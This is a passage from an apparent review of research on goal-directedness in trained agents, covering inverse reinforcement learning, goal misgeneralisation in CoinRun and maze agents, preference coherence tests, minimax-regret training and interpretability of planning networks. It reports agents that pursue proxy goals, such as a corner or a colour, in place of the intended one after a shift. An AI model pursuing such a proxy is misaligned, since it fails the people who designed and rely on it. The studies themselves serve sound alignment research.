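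Xu and Rivera tried this in 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose to stay in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. They also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, some using one random token of each text as the training signal and others using every token. A classifier given the models' internal activity could tell the versions apart on a different set of maths problems. However, learning from one token is a loose analogy for having a distant goal, and the classifier may only have detected the training method. Since the approach doesn't identify a goal, it can't show whether an agent keeps the same one after a shift.

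### Many utility functions, one policy

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. MEG gives this function a score of 0, because the function predicts only random behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that other ambiguities remain even with unlimited data.

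Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a second reward function also adds 0.3 for each square the mouse moves nearer the cheese and subtracts 0.3 for each square it moves away. From a given starting point, these extra rewards add up to the same total on every route to the cheese, so the best route does not change. The ambiguity between cheese and light in the training rooms is more serious, because it leads to different choices once the cheese and the light are in different places.

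Observing an agent in new environments can remove much of the serious kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who can choose the environments needs relatively few of them to identify an agent's reward closely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents with a Boltzmann-like element of randomness and found that observing the same reward in sufficiently different environments also resolves the ambiguity. Both results assume that the agent has the same reward throughout, which is the point in dispute among the three views. An experimenter can use these results to infer the agent's utility function if there is only one, but not to establish that there is only one. If no single function fits the agent's behaviour in all the environments, that is evidence against the assumption, unless mistakes or false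 beliefs explain the mismatch.

False beliefs seriously complicate the test. A mouse that runs to the lamp may like light, or it may want cheese and expect to find it there. The experimenter could distinguish these explanations by showing the mouse, before it chooses, that there is no cheese under the lamp.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its choices without knowing its beliefs. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how each works in its training population. It then meets patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one causal model that fits the training data perfectly, B would help 80% of these patients and A 20%. Under another model that fits just as well, B would help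 40% and A 80%. An observer cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

The observer can conclude only that the AI's estimate of B's advantage lies between −40 and 80 percentage points. If the AI might be pursuing a proxy that usually but not always agrees with the patient's health, the range widens to between −64 and 82. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if an agent knows that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how, past behaviour does not rule out any choice. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. These results apply to agents that maximise expected utility perfectly, so a failed prediction is not in itself evidence that an agent has no stable goal.

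### How the experimenter's choices affect the result

MEG can score an agent that avoids a goal as highly as one that pursues it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for cheese, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour perfectly. If the experimenter always put the lamp on the opposite side from the cheese, the cheese-seeker would never reach the lamp and would score 0.69 for light as well, so the example placed the lamp and cheese independently. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative whenever an agent does worse than random behaviour on a utility function, but they leave it unsigned for simplicity.

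The size of the goal also affects the score. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal region of between one and four squares. Measured against the true reward, the optimal policy scored 37.8 with a one-square goal and 18.9 with a four-square goal. A larger goal is easier to reach by chance, so reaching it is weaker evidence of purpose. When they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the region. An agent whose goal included all four squares looked as if its goal were only the nearest ones. Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about how finely to specify a goal therefore applies even when an agent's reward is known exactly. An evaluator can tell the two goals apart by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether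 the agent goes to the others.

An experimenter can also miss a goal by leaving it off the list of candidates to test. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate a grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal square in 98.9% of attempts, so anyone who measured only success would conclude that reaching it was the model's only goal. But the model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Some wrong moves would have gone that way by chance, so the 75% must be compared with a baseline to show how strongly the key attracted the model.

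The same study shows why measures of goals need to allow for ability. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls, although its instructions stayed the same. An observer who scored it only by its moves would conclude that it cared less about the goal in difficult grids. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that avoids this problem. It measures an agent's abilities in separate tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could do. For a mouse that stalls in an unfamiliar room, the first step would be to check whether it can still see the cheese and walk to it.

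## What reinforcement-learning agents do in changed environments

Experimenters can separate things that always occurred together in training, like the cheese and the light in the mouse example, and see which one the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement-learning agents. They used games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, so their agents had to learn skills that worked in levels they had never seen. The researchers then changed one feature of the levels.

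### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

In a maze game, an agent controlling a mouse was trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was then placed at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Other agents were trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, so going to the corner did not always reach it. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

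A second maze task removed position as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere in the maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. (This leaves out trials in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.)

In the last game, the agent collected keys, each of which opened one chest, and earned a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. A rule such as "go towards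 keys" would explain this, but so would a goal of collecting keys combined with a mistaken belief that the displayed keys were part of the maze.

The agents' failures in these games looked purposeful, but the results don't show whether the agents were maximising a proxy or following heuristics. In CoinRun, an agent trying to get as far right as possible and an agent that simply goes right when the way is clear would both run past the coin.

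Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of goals with rules to example paths through a small grid. It assigned a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent to a path that led to the goal's former location, and 7% to a path that got stuck. The comparison can therefore distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, but Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

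### Two proxies in one agent

These experiments use PPO, an algorithm that trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO uses the critic's estimates to evaluate how well the actor's choices turned out.

Langosco and colleagues showed the CoinRun critic 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent that maximised them would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far.

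The actor's proxy goal was therefore to move right, while the critic's was to be at the wall. The agent's behaviour did not maximise the number that the critic attaches to each situation. This is a warning for anyone testing the mechanistic reading of utility maximisation, because those numbers make the critic seem like the obvious place to find the agent's utility function.

### Following a bad guide

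Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a stricter definition, which requires that a little extra training or prompting would be enough for the agent to achieve the intended goal after the shift. This excludes agents that pursue something else because they can no longer do what the designer wanted.

One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed from one episode to the next. It often trained alongside a bot that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that used a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, a capability failure that hurt its score much less.

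The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information to notice that it was losing points and try another order. Its failure to do so supports Turner's claim that training with reward does not automatically make reward the goal. However, this is only one agent, and a system that understood more about its training might behave differently.

In another game, the agent earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting them. They also collected some apples, so their behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". Agents trained on 100-step episodes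 had experienced levels without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation. The examples therefore show that it can happen, but not how often.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to favour colour over shape, because it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in that test. The software shrinks each image before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking removed the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because the line was missing from the image it received.

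The researchers built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and training levels. Most of these agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Most agents in both groups still navigated competently.

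Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel cannot see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both objects and may choose the line because of its shape.

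To test this explanation, the researchers trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. Of the agents that favoured one line, about half favoured the red and half the green. An agent's preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Channels therefore explain much of the apparent preference for colour, but not all of it. Some agents were trained to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one channel. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also divided about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

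These results make it hard to infer an agent's goal from its training record, because two agents can train on the same task and earn the same reward, yet pursue different objects after the distribution shifts. They also show that a phrase such as "seeks yellow things" may describe the goal in the wrong terms, because the agent may be responding to a signal in one colour channel.

The study contains little sign of the cyclic preferences that a bundle of heuristics could produce. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, the researchers list one that chose cyan over yellow, yellow over purple, and purple over cyan, but they attribute the cycle to chance because the agent's preferences were so weak. Other agents were unusual in different ways. One was the only agent of the 512 that remained highly competent while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

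### Choices between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young tested much more systematically whether agents' choices are consistent with one another after a shift. Their agents had up to 200 steps to reach a goal object in a maze of 8 by 8 squares. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possible goals. Each agent was a network with 4.8 million weights that took an image of the whole maze as input.

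The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each goal, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 agents. Each training maze contained only the current goal object, so the agents had never had to choose between objects.

Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first.

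To measure coherence, they used Elo scores, which were invented to rank chess players. Each object gets a score $V$, and an agent chooses object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

This is Boltzmann-rational choice on a different scale. An agent chooses an option with a 200-point lead over the alternative 76% of the time. If $A$ leads $B$ by 200 points and $B$ leads $C$ by 200, then $A$ leads $C$ by 400, so the agent should choose $A$ over $C$ 91% of the time. If it usually chose $C$ over $A$ instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of scores could fit all three choices.

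For each agent, Brown and Young divided the 276 pairs into four groups of 69. They fitted the 24 scores to three of the groups, used them to predict which object the agent would favour in each pair of the fourth, and repeated this until each group had been predicted once. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This average covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes pairs where the agent's choice rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

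Some of the wrong predictions must be due to chance. If an agent had no preference and reached one object or the other in every episode, its choice rates would still differ by at least 10 points in more than a third of pairs, and no method could predict which object it would seem to favour. The agents may therefore be a little more coherent than the figure indicates.

However, averaging over 100 mazes could also hide inconsistency. The agent described earlier takes the nearer object if the distances differ a lot and otherwise takes the redder one, and its choices form a cycle when three objects are at fixed distances. In Brown and Young's tests, the distances changed from maze to maze, so nearness would favour each object equally often. The agent would choose the redder object more than half the time in every pair, and Elo scores would correctly predict its favourite even though its individual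 choices depended on context.

### How earlier goals persist

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that shared a feature, such as the colour red, to see how much each feature mattered to an agent. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect of any shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the weakest effect, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

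An agent trained with a blue diamond as its goal, and then a red cross, kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, even though neither had brought it any reward in the second stage.

If the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and weakened the effect of the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. An agent that already goes to red objects can earn the reward without learning much about crosses. Similarly, a mouse that had learned to follow light might learn little about cheese in later rooms if the cheese was always beside the lamp.

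### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, called *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's millions of weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. In a simplified version, each colour and shape has a weight, and the value of an object is the sum of its two weights. If the goal object has value $v_g$ at the start of a stage, training changes both of its weights by

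$$\Delta w = \frac{T-v_g}{2}$$

so that its value ends at a target $T$. The target is finite because the method assumes that trained agents are not perfectly reliable. The weights of features the goal does not have stay the same.

If $T = 2$ and all weights start at zero, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a weight of 1 each. A red cross then has a value of 1, so a second stage of training on it adds only 0.5 each to red and cross.

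| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, an earlier preference persists. In the third, the preference for red is stronger and the preference for crosses weaker than in an agent trained only on the red cross. The red diamond has a value of 2.5 and the red cross only 2, so this agent would choose the red diamond about 62% of the time when it reached either object. The second stage rewarded only red crosses but never included a red diamond, so nothing corrected the older preference.

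The full method also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It uses 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured how much of the gap in prediction error it closed between random guessing and the best possible fit with a separate set of scores for every agent. The full method closed about 79% of this gap. A version without the stages before the last closed 59%, and one that treated both stages as simultaneous closed 78%. Earlier goals therefore matter a good deal. Their order matters little on average, but it can make a large difference when the goals share a feature.

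Even when the researchers fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage, its error on agents trained in two stages was about half that of random guessing.

### Coherent choices without a preserved goal

An agent's choices can be coherent after a distribution shift without following the utility function that seemed to describe its behaviour in training. In its last stage of training, the agent in the third row of the table goes only to red crosses. An observer would naturally assign it a utility of 1 for reaching a red cross and 0 for everything else. In the new mazes, the agent prefers red diamonds. Its choices there still fit a single set of scores, but not the ones the observer assigned.

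Brown and Young fitted the Elo scores to choices the agent made after the shift, so a high accuracy shows only that those choices are consistent with one another. To show that the agent had kept its goal, they would have had to fit the scores to its behaviour in training.

A defender of utility maximisation could reply that the agent had valued red and diamonds all along and the observer chose the wrong function. This may be true, since the network's weights did not change between training and testing. But the agent's behaviour during that last stage fits both functions equally well, so saying that it kept its utility function doesn't help the observer predict what it will do. Brown and Young could make predictions because they knew the agent's earlier training and how other agents had responded to similar training.

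If calling an agent a utility maximiser means only that a utility function predicts its choices, the results favour the view that agents maximise some simple function after a shift, often a function of a proxy. They are much weaker evidence about mechanism, because a network could choose coherently by moving towards whichever object attracted it more, without representing any outcome. Turner and others later examined the internals of a maze-solving network to predict when it would seek cheese, which tests for mechanism more directly.

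Brown and Young's agents were also small, and all used the same kind of network and training algorithm. Brown and Young ran each training sequence with only one random seed, and argue that having many similar sequences partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for averages across agents, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that an individual agent might have had different preferences with another seed.

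The agents chose only between pairs of objects, so the results can't show how a third object would affect their choices. The tests also didn't involve gambles, so the results show how consistently the agents rank objects but not whether they weigh utilities by probability, as an expected-utility maximiser must.

### Training against the worst case

A designer might prevent goal misgeneralisation by training more often on the levels where a proxy fails. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) first explain why ordinary training can leave a proxy in place. Suppose the cheese and lamp are apart in only 1% of the mouse's training rooms. If reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, a mouse that always goes to the lamp still averages 0.99. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could produce this mouse.

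Their first theorem generalises the example. Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of training levels in which an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy can lose more than $C$ relative to the best possible score, and let $\beta$ be the proportion of such levels after the shift. In the remaining levels, an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy also gets the best possible score. Scores lie between 0 and 1. If training guarantees only a score within $\varepsilon$ of the best and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy meets that standard, pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift, and scores more than $\beta C$ below the best possible there. The theorem does not show that training is likely to produce this policy.

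The alternative is *minimax regret*. An adversary chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ that makes the agent's regret $G$, its shortfall from the best possible score, as large as possible, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that keeps this worst case small:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The adversary would always put the cheese and lamp apart if the mouse followed the light. This would raise the mouse's regret from 0.01 to 1, so its mistake would no longer have a negligible effect on training.

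The second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after any shift to levels the adversary could have chosen. This is because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of those levels, including the one it meets after training.

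It matters that the adversary maximises regret, because one that minimised the agent's score could put the cheese behind a wall that no mouse could pass. The mouse would fail, but its regret would be zero, since no policy could do better, and it would learn nothing about whether to prefer cheese to light.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the proportion of training levels that separated the goal from the proxy, using values from 0.001% to 10% as well as 0% and 100%. They compared ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels with two methods that approximate the adversary. Both methods store levels where the agent's regret seems high and reuse them, and one also makes small edits to them.

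With ordinary training, agents in the corner and keys tasks pursued the proxy unless it differed from the goal in at least about 10% of levels. In the dish task, about 1% was enough for agents to pursue the goal. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese at 1%, and some did so at lower proportions. When the researchers gave the editing method the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three tasks even when the goal and proxy differed in only 0.001% of levels.

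Designers of more complicated systems will rarely know the best possible score, so the more practical version estimated it from the highest score the agent had reached in a level. In the keys task, this made the editing method perform worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely got a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better they could have done and did not select those levels often enough.

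The methods could also fail when no training level separated the goal from the proxy, because the adversary could reuse only levels it had already found. The editing method could overcome this only if its edits could create levels that separated the two. The theorem is similarly limited to levels that the adversary could choose. It also assumes that the reward correctly identifies the intended goal in those levels, which are often the unusual cases where designers are most likely to get the reward wrong.

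### What more varied training can fix

More varied training often helps agents learn the intended goal when the variation separates that goal from its proxy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level sought it wherever it appeared in the level at test time, so they had learned something more general than a list of coin positions.

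The total amount of variety in training matters less than whether it separates the intended goal from its proxy. CoinRun generated new obstacles and layouts for every level, but this did not teach the agent to seek the coin while the coin stayed at the end. Variety that improves an agent's skills without separating the goal from the proxy could even be harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of how much reward it will get. If the reward model favours the wrong goal, a better model of the world lets the agent pursue that goal more competently.

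These results support part of the argument that varied training selects for the intended goal, because training removed a proxy when it included enough levels where the proxy failed. But an agent trained with coins in many positions might still be seeking round objects, or the signal that the coin's colour produces in one of its input channels, unless the designer thought to vary shape and colour too.

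Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with relying on more varied data. They imagine an assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings with friends. Since the user always met them in restaurants, the assistant might learn to book restaurants instead of finding out where the user would like to meet. It might then keep booking tables during the pandemic, when the user would prefer video calls. Even data on thousands of users and restaurants might not have included a pandemic. Shah and colleagues suggest estimating what proportion of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralisation when they change, which would show how often designers should expect such failures.

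## What goals, planning and heuristics have been found inside trained networks

The CoinRun agent's behaviour could not show whether it was pursuing a proxy goal or following a rule, so telling these apart requires studying what its network computes. Each layer of a network produces numbers, called *activations*, that later layers use. If a network uses *look-ahead*, meaning that it works out how to reach an outcome, some of its activations should represent future moves or states, and changing them should change what the agent does. If the network only stores rules, features of the present situation should lead to an action without this intermediate step. A network can also combine look-ahead with stored rules.

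### Cheese and the corner in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. It examines one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which during training had always found the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Turner, who had helped devise shard theory, supervised the study.

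The researchers first tried to predict which way the agent would go. In about 5,000 mazes, they found the *decision square*, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. They then fitted a statistical model to three features of each maze: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the cheese to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. On mazes not used for fitting, the model correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would be correct 71.4% of the time, so the three features remove a little over a third of the errors.

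Straight-line distance is the most informative of these features about utility maximisation. An agent that weighed the cheese against the length of the walk should respond to the number of steps, because walls often make the walk much longer than the straight line. Yet straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Like wall colour in the mouse's rooms, it affected the choice without affecting the outcome. We would expect this from a rule that responds to cheese when it looks close. Mini and colleagues found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in larger or smaller regions.

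### Changing the network's activations

About halfway through the maze network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that covers the maze like a coarse map. The researchers inspected these channels and found eleven with high values where the cheese is.

A network may represent something without using it. The researchers tested whether this one used the eleven channels by *activation patching*. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the channels' activations into a run on the first maze, and let that run continue. Patching changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

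The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the agent's usual path to the corner and often failed elsewhere. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

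A third technique, *steering*, adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. To make a steering vector for cheese, the researchers recorded the activations in a maze with cheese and subtracted the activations in the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector during a run, the agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

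These one-way effects make it doubtful that each vector controls how much the agent values something. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the subtraction may change what the agent detects rather than its goal.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Their evidence clearly shows that cheese and the corner both influence the agent, and that the maze's layout helps determine which influence prevails, but it is less clear that these are two goals. An agent that wanted only cheese might behave similarly if it often failed to register distant cheese and went to where cheese had always been. However, at least one channel marks the cheese in very different parts of the maze, so the information gets at least halfway through the network. The researchers found eleven channels for cheese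 but no comparable set for the corner, and they did not explain how the network settles conflicts between the two, so shard theory's account of bidding remains untested.

### Plans that researchers can read

Mini and colleagues did not examine how the network finds its way through a maze, so their study doesn't show whether it looks ahead. Researchers have found much better evidence of look-ahead in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a grid onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible.

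The networks in these studies have a design called DRC, which runs the same few layers several times before each move (in the main studies, three layers three times) and carries activations over from one move to the next. The designers gave the network no model of the game and no search procedure. It learned from rewards alone: 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step.

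Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with *linear probes*. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. For each possible answer $k$, a linear probe computes a score

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and it predicts the answer with the highest score. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. With 32 activations per square and five possible answers, this probe had only 160 weights. It did far better than a similar probe that received the board itself, so the network must already have done most of the work of predicting the pushes. When the researchers drew the predictions for all the squares on one board, they usually formed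 connected paths from boxes to targets.

The researchers then changed these plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with the same choice for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. Adding the probe's weights $w_k$ to the activations on a few squares made the network represent the long route. The agent then walked the long route in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and pushed the box along the long route in 56–81%. Adding random weights of similar size succeeded in 4–34% of attempts.

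Extra computation improved the agent's plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before it moved, the plan in its activations came steadily closer to what the agent later did. In some levels, the plan first took a direct route to a target, then switched to a longer one because the first was blocked. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting only once the network represented these plans well.

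Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in much harder levels. Their probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they tried to make the agent push a box in a particular direction, they succeeded only 49.3% of the time, partly because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would trap the box. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted getting the box to move in any of the three other directions as a success. If they stopped interfering with a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one, a correction that a stored link between a cue and a push would not make.

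Near the start of a level, the agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step carried a penalty of 0.1. Its plans were worse than average when it started to circle and improved faster while it circled. When the researchers made it wait for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still, standing still replaced much of the circling. A measure of goal-directedness based only on moves would count these circles as mistakes.

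### How the network builds a plan

Probes can mislead because they give weight to any activation that correlates with the right answer, whether or not the network uses it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying the network's channels and weights directly. It reports that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of the plan. In one of these *path channels*, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will move right. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

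The network builds a plan by extending paths. It first marks possible pushes next to the boxes and targets. It then applies small grids of weights at every square, which extend each path by one square in the same direction or, more weakly, round a corner. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing its last few squares so that another path can form. If two paths start from the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights that connect two competing directions, both paths stayed active.

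Each of these small grids is a rule about neighbouring squares that involves no goal, but together they compute the consequences of moves the agent has not yet made. The network therefore isn't clearly an example of either heuristics or planning, and it gives some support to Pope and Turner's idea that a planner can develop from simple rules.

The network's choice between routes is less like utility maximisation. Suppose one route to a target crosses six squares and another crosses ten, and the network extends each path by one square from both ends at every pass. The short route is complete after three passes and the long one after five, and this head start lets the short route suppress the other. The agent takes the shorter route, which its reward favours, but no activation needs to represent the length of either route or the reward lost along it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the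 real network's preference for short routes works roughly this way, and they used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

They conclude that the network is a learned optimiser of the kind that *Risks from Learned Optimization* described, with a learned value that differs harmlessly from the reward. That is a reasonable description if connecting a box to a target counts as the objective. However, the network doesn't predict the reward from each complete plan and choose the plan with the highest total. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan, did not find one, and tentatively concluded that the network does not search by generating several plans and comparing their predicted values. The later study found competition between routes, but the winner depends on the strength of activations that don't track the reward.

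### Larger and unfamiliar levels

Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network still formed sensible plans in unfamiliar levels, such as when there were extra boxes, when walls appeared or disappeared during play, and even when the agent was missing from the board. These examples do not show how often it succeeds.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on larger levels. Its final stage accepted only boards of 10 by 10 squares, so they replaced it with a simpler one that could read the network's activations for a board of any size. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels (45%) that fitted within the original dimensions, and 64 of 484 (13%) that exceeded them in both directions. Harder puzzles and more boxes may explain some of the drop, and the new final stage only approximated the old one. They also tested the network on simpler puzzles made of long zigzag corridors.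 It solved these on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every larger board, however much computing time it had.

In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that extend paths, multiplying them by 1.4. This helped the network hold longer paths in place and solve a level of 40 by 40 squares. The original network had the right method for such a level but failed because its paths were too weak at that distance. This was a capability failure and gives no reason to think the agent's goal had changed or disappeared.

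### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban networks learned to plan from rewards alone, whereas the training of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, encouraged look-ahead more directly. The engine combines a neural network with a search program that tries out possible continuations and spends more time on promising ones. The network was trained to predict, from the position alone, how much time the search would spend on each move. The studies described here remove the search program, so the network chooses a move after a single pass through its 15 layers. They show what a network can learn by imitating search results, which is weaker evidence about what ordinary training on rewards produces.

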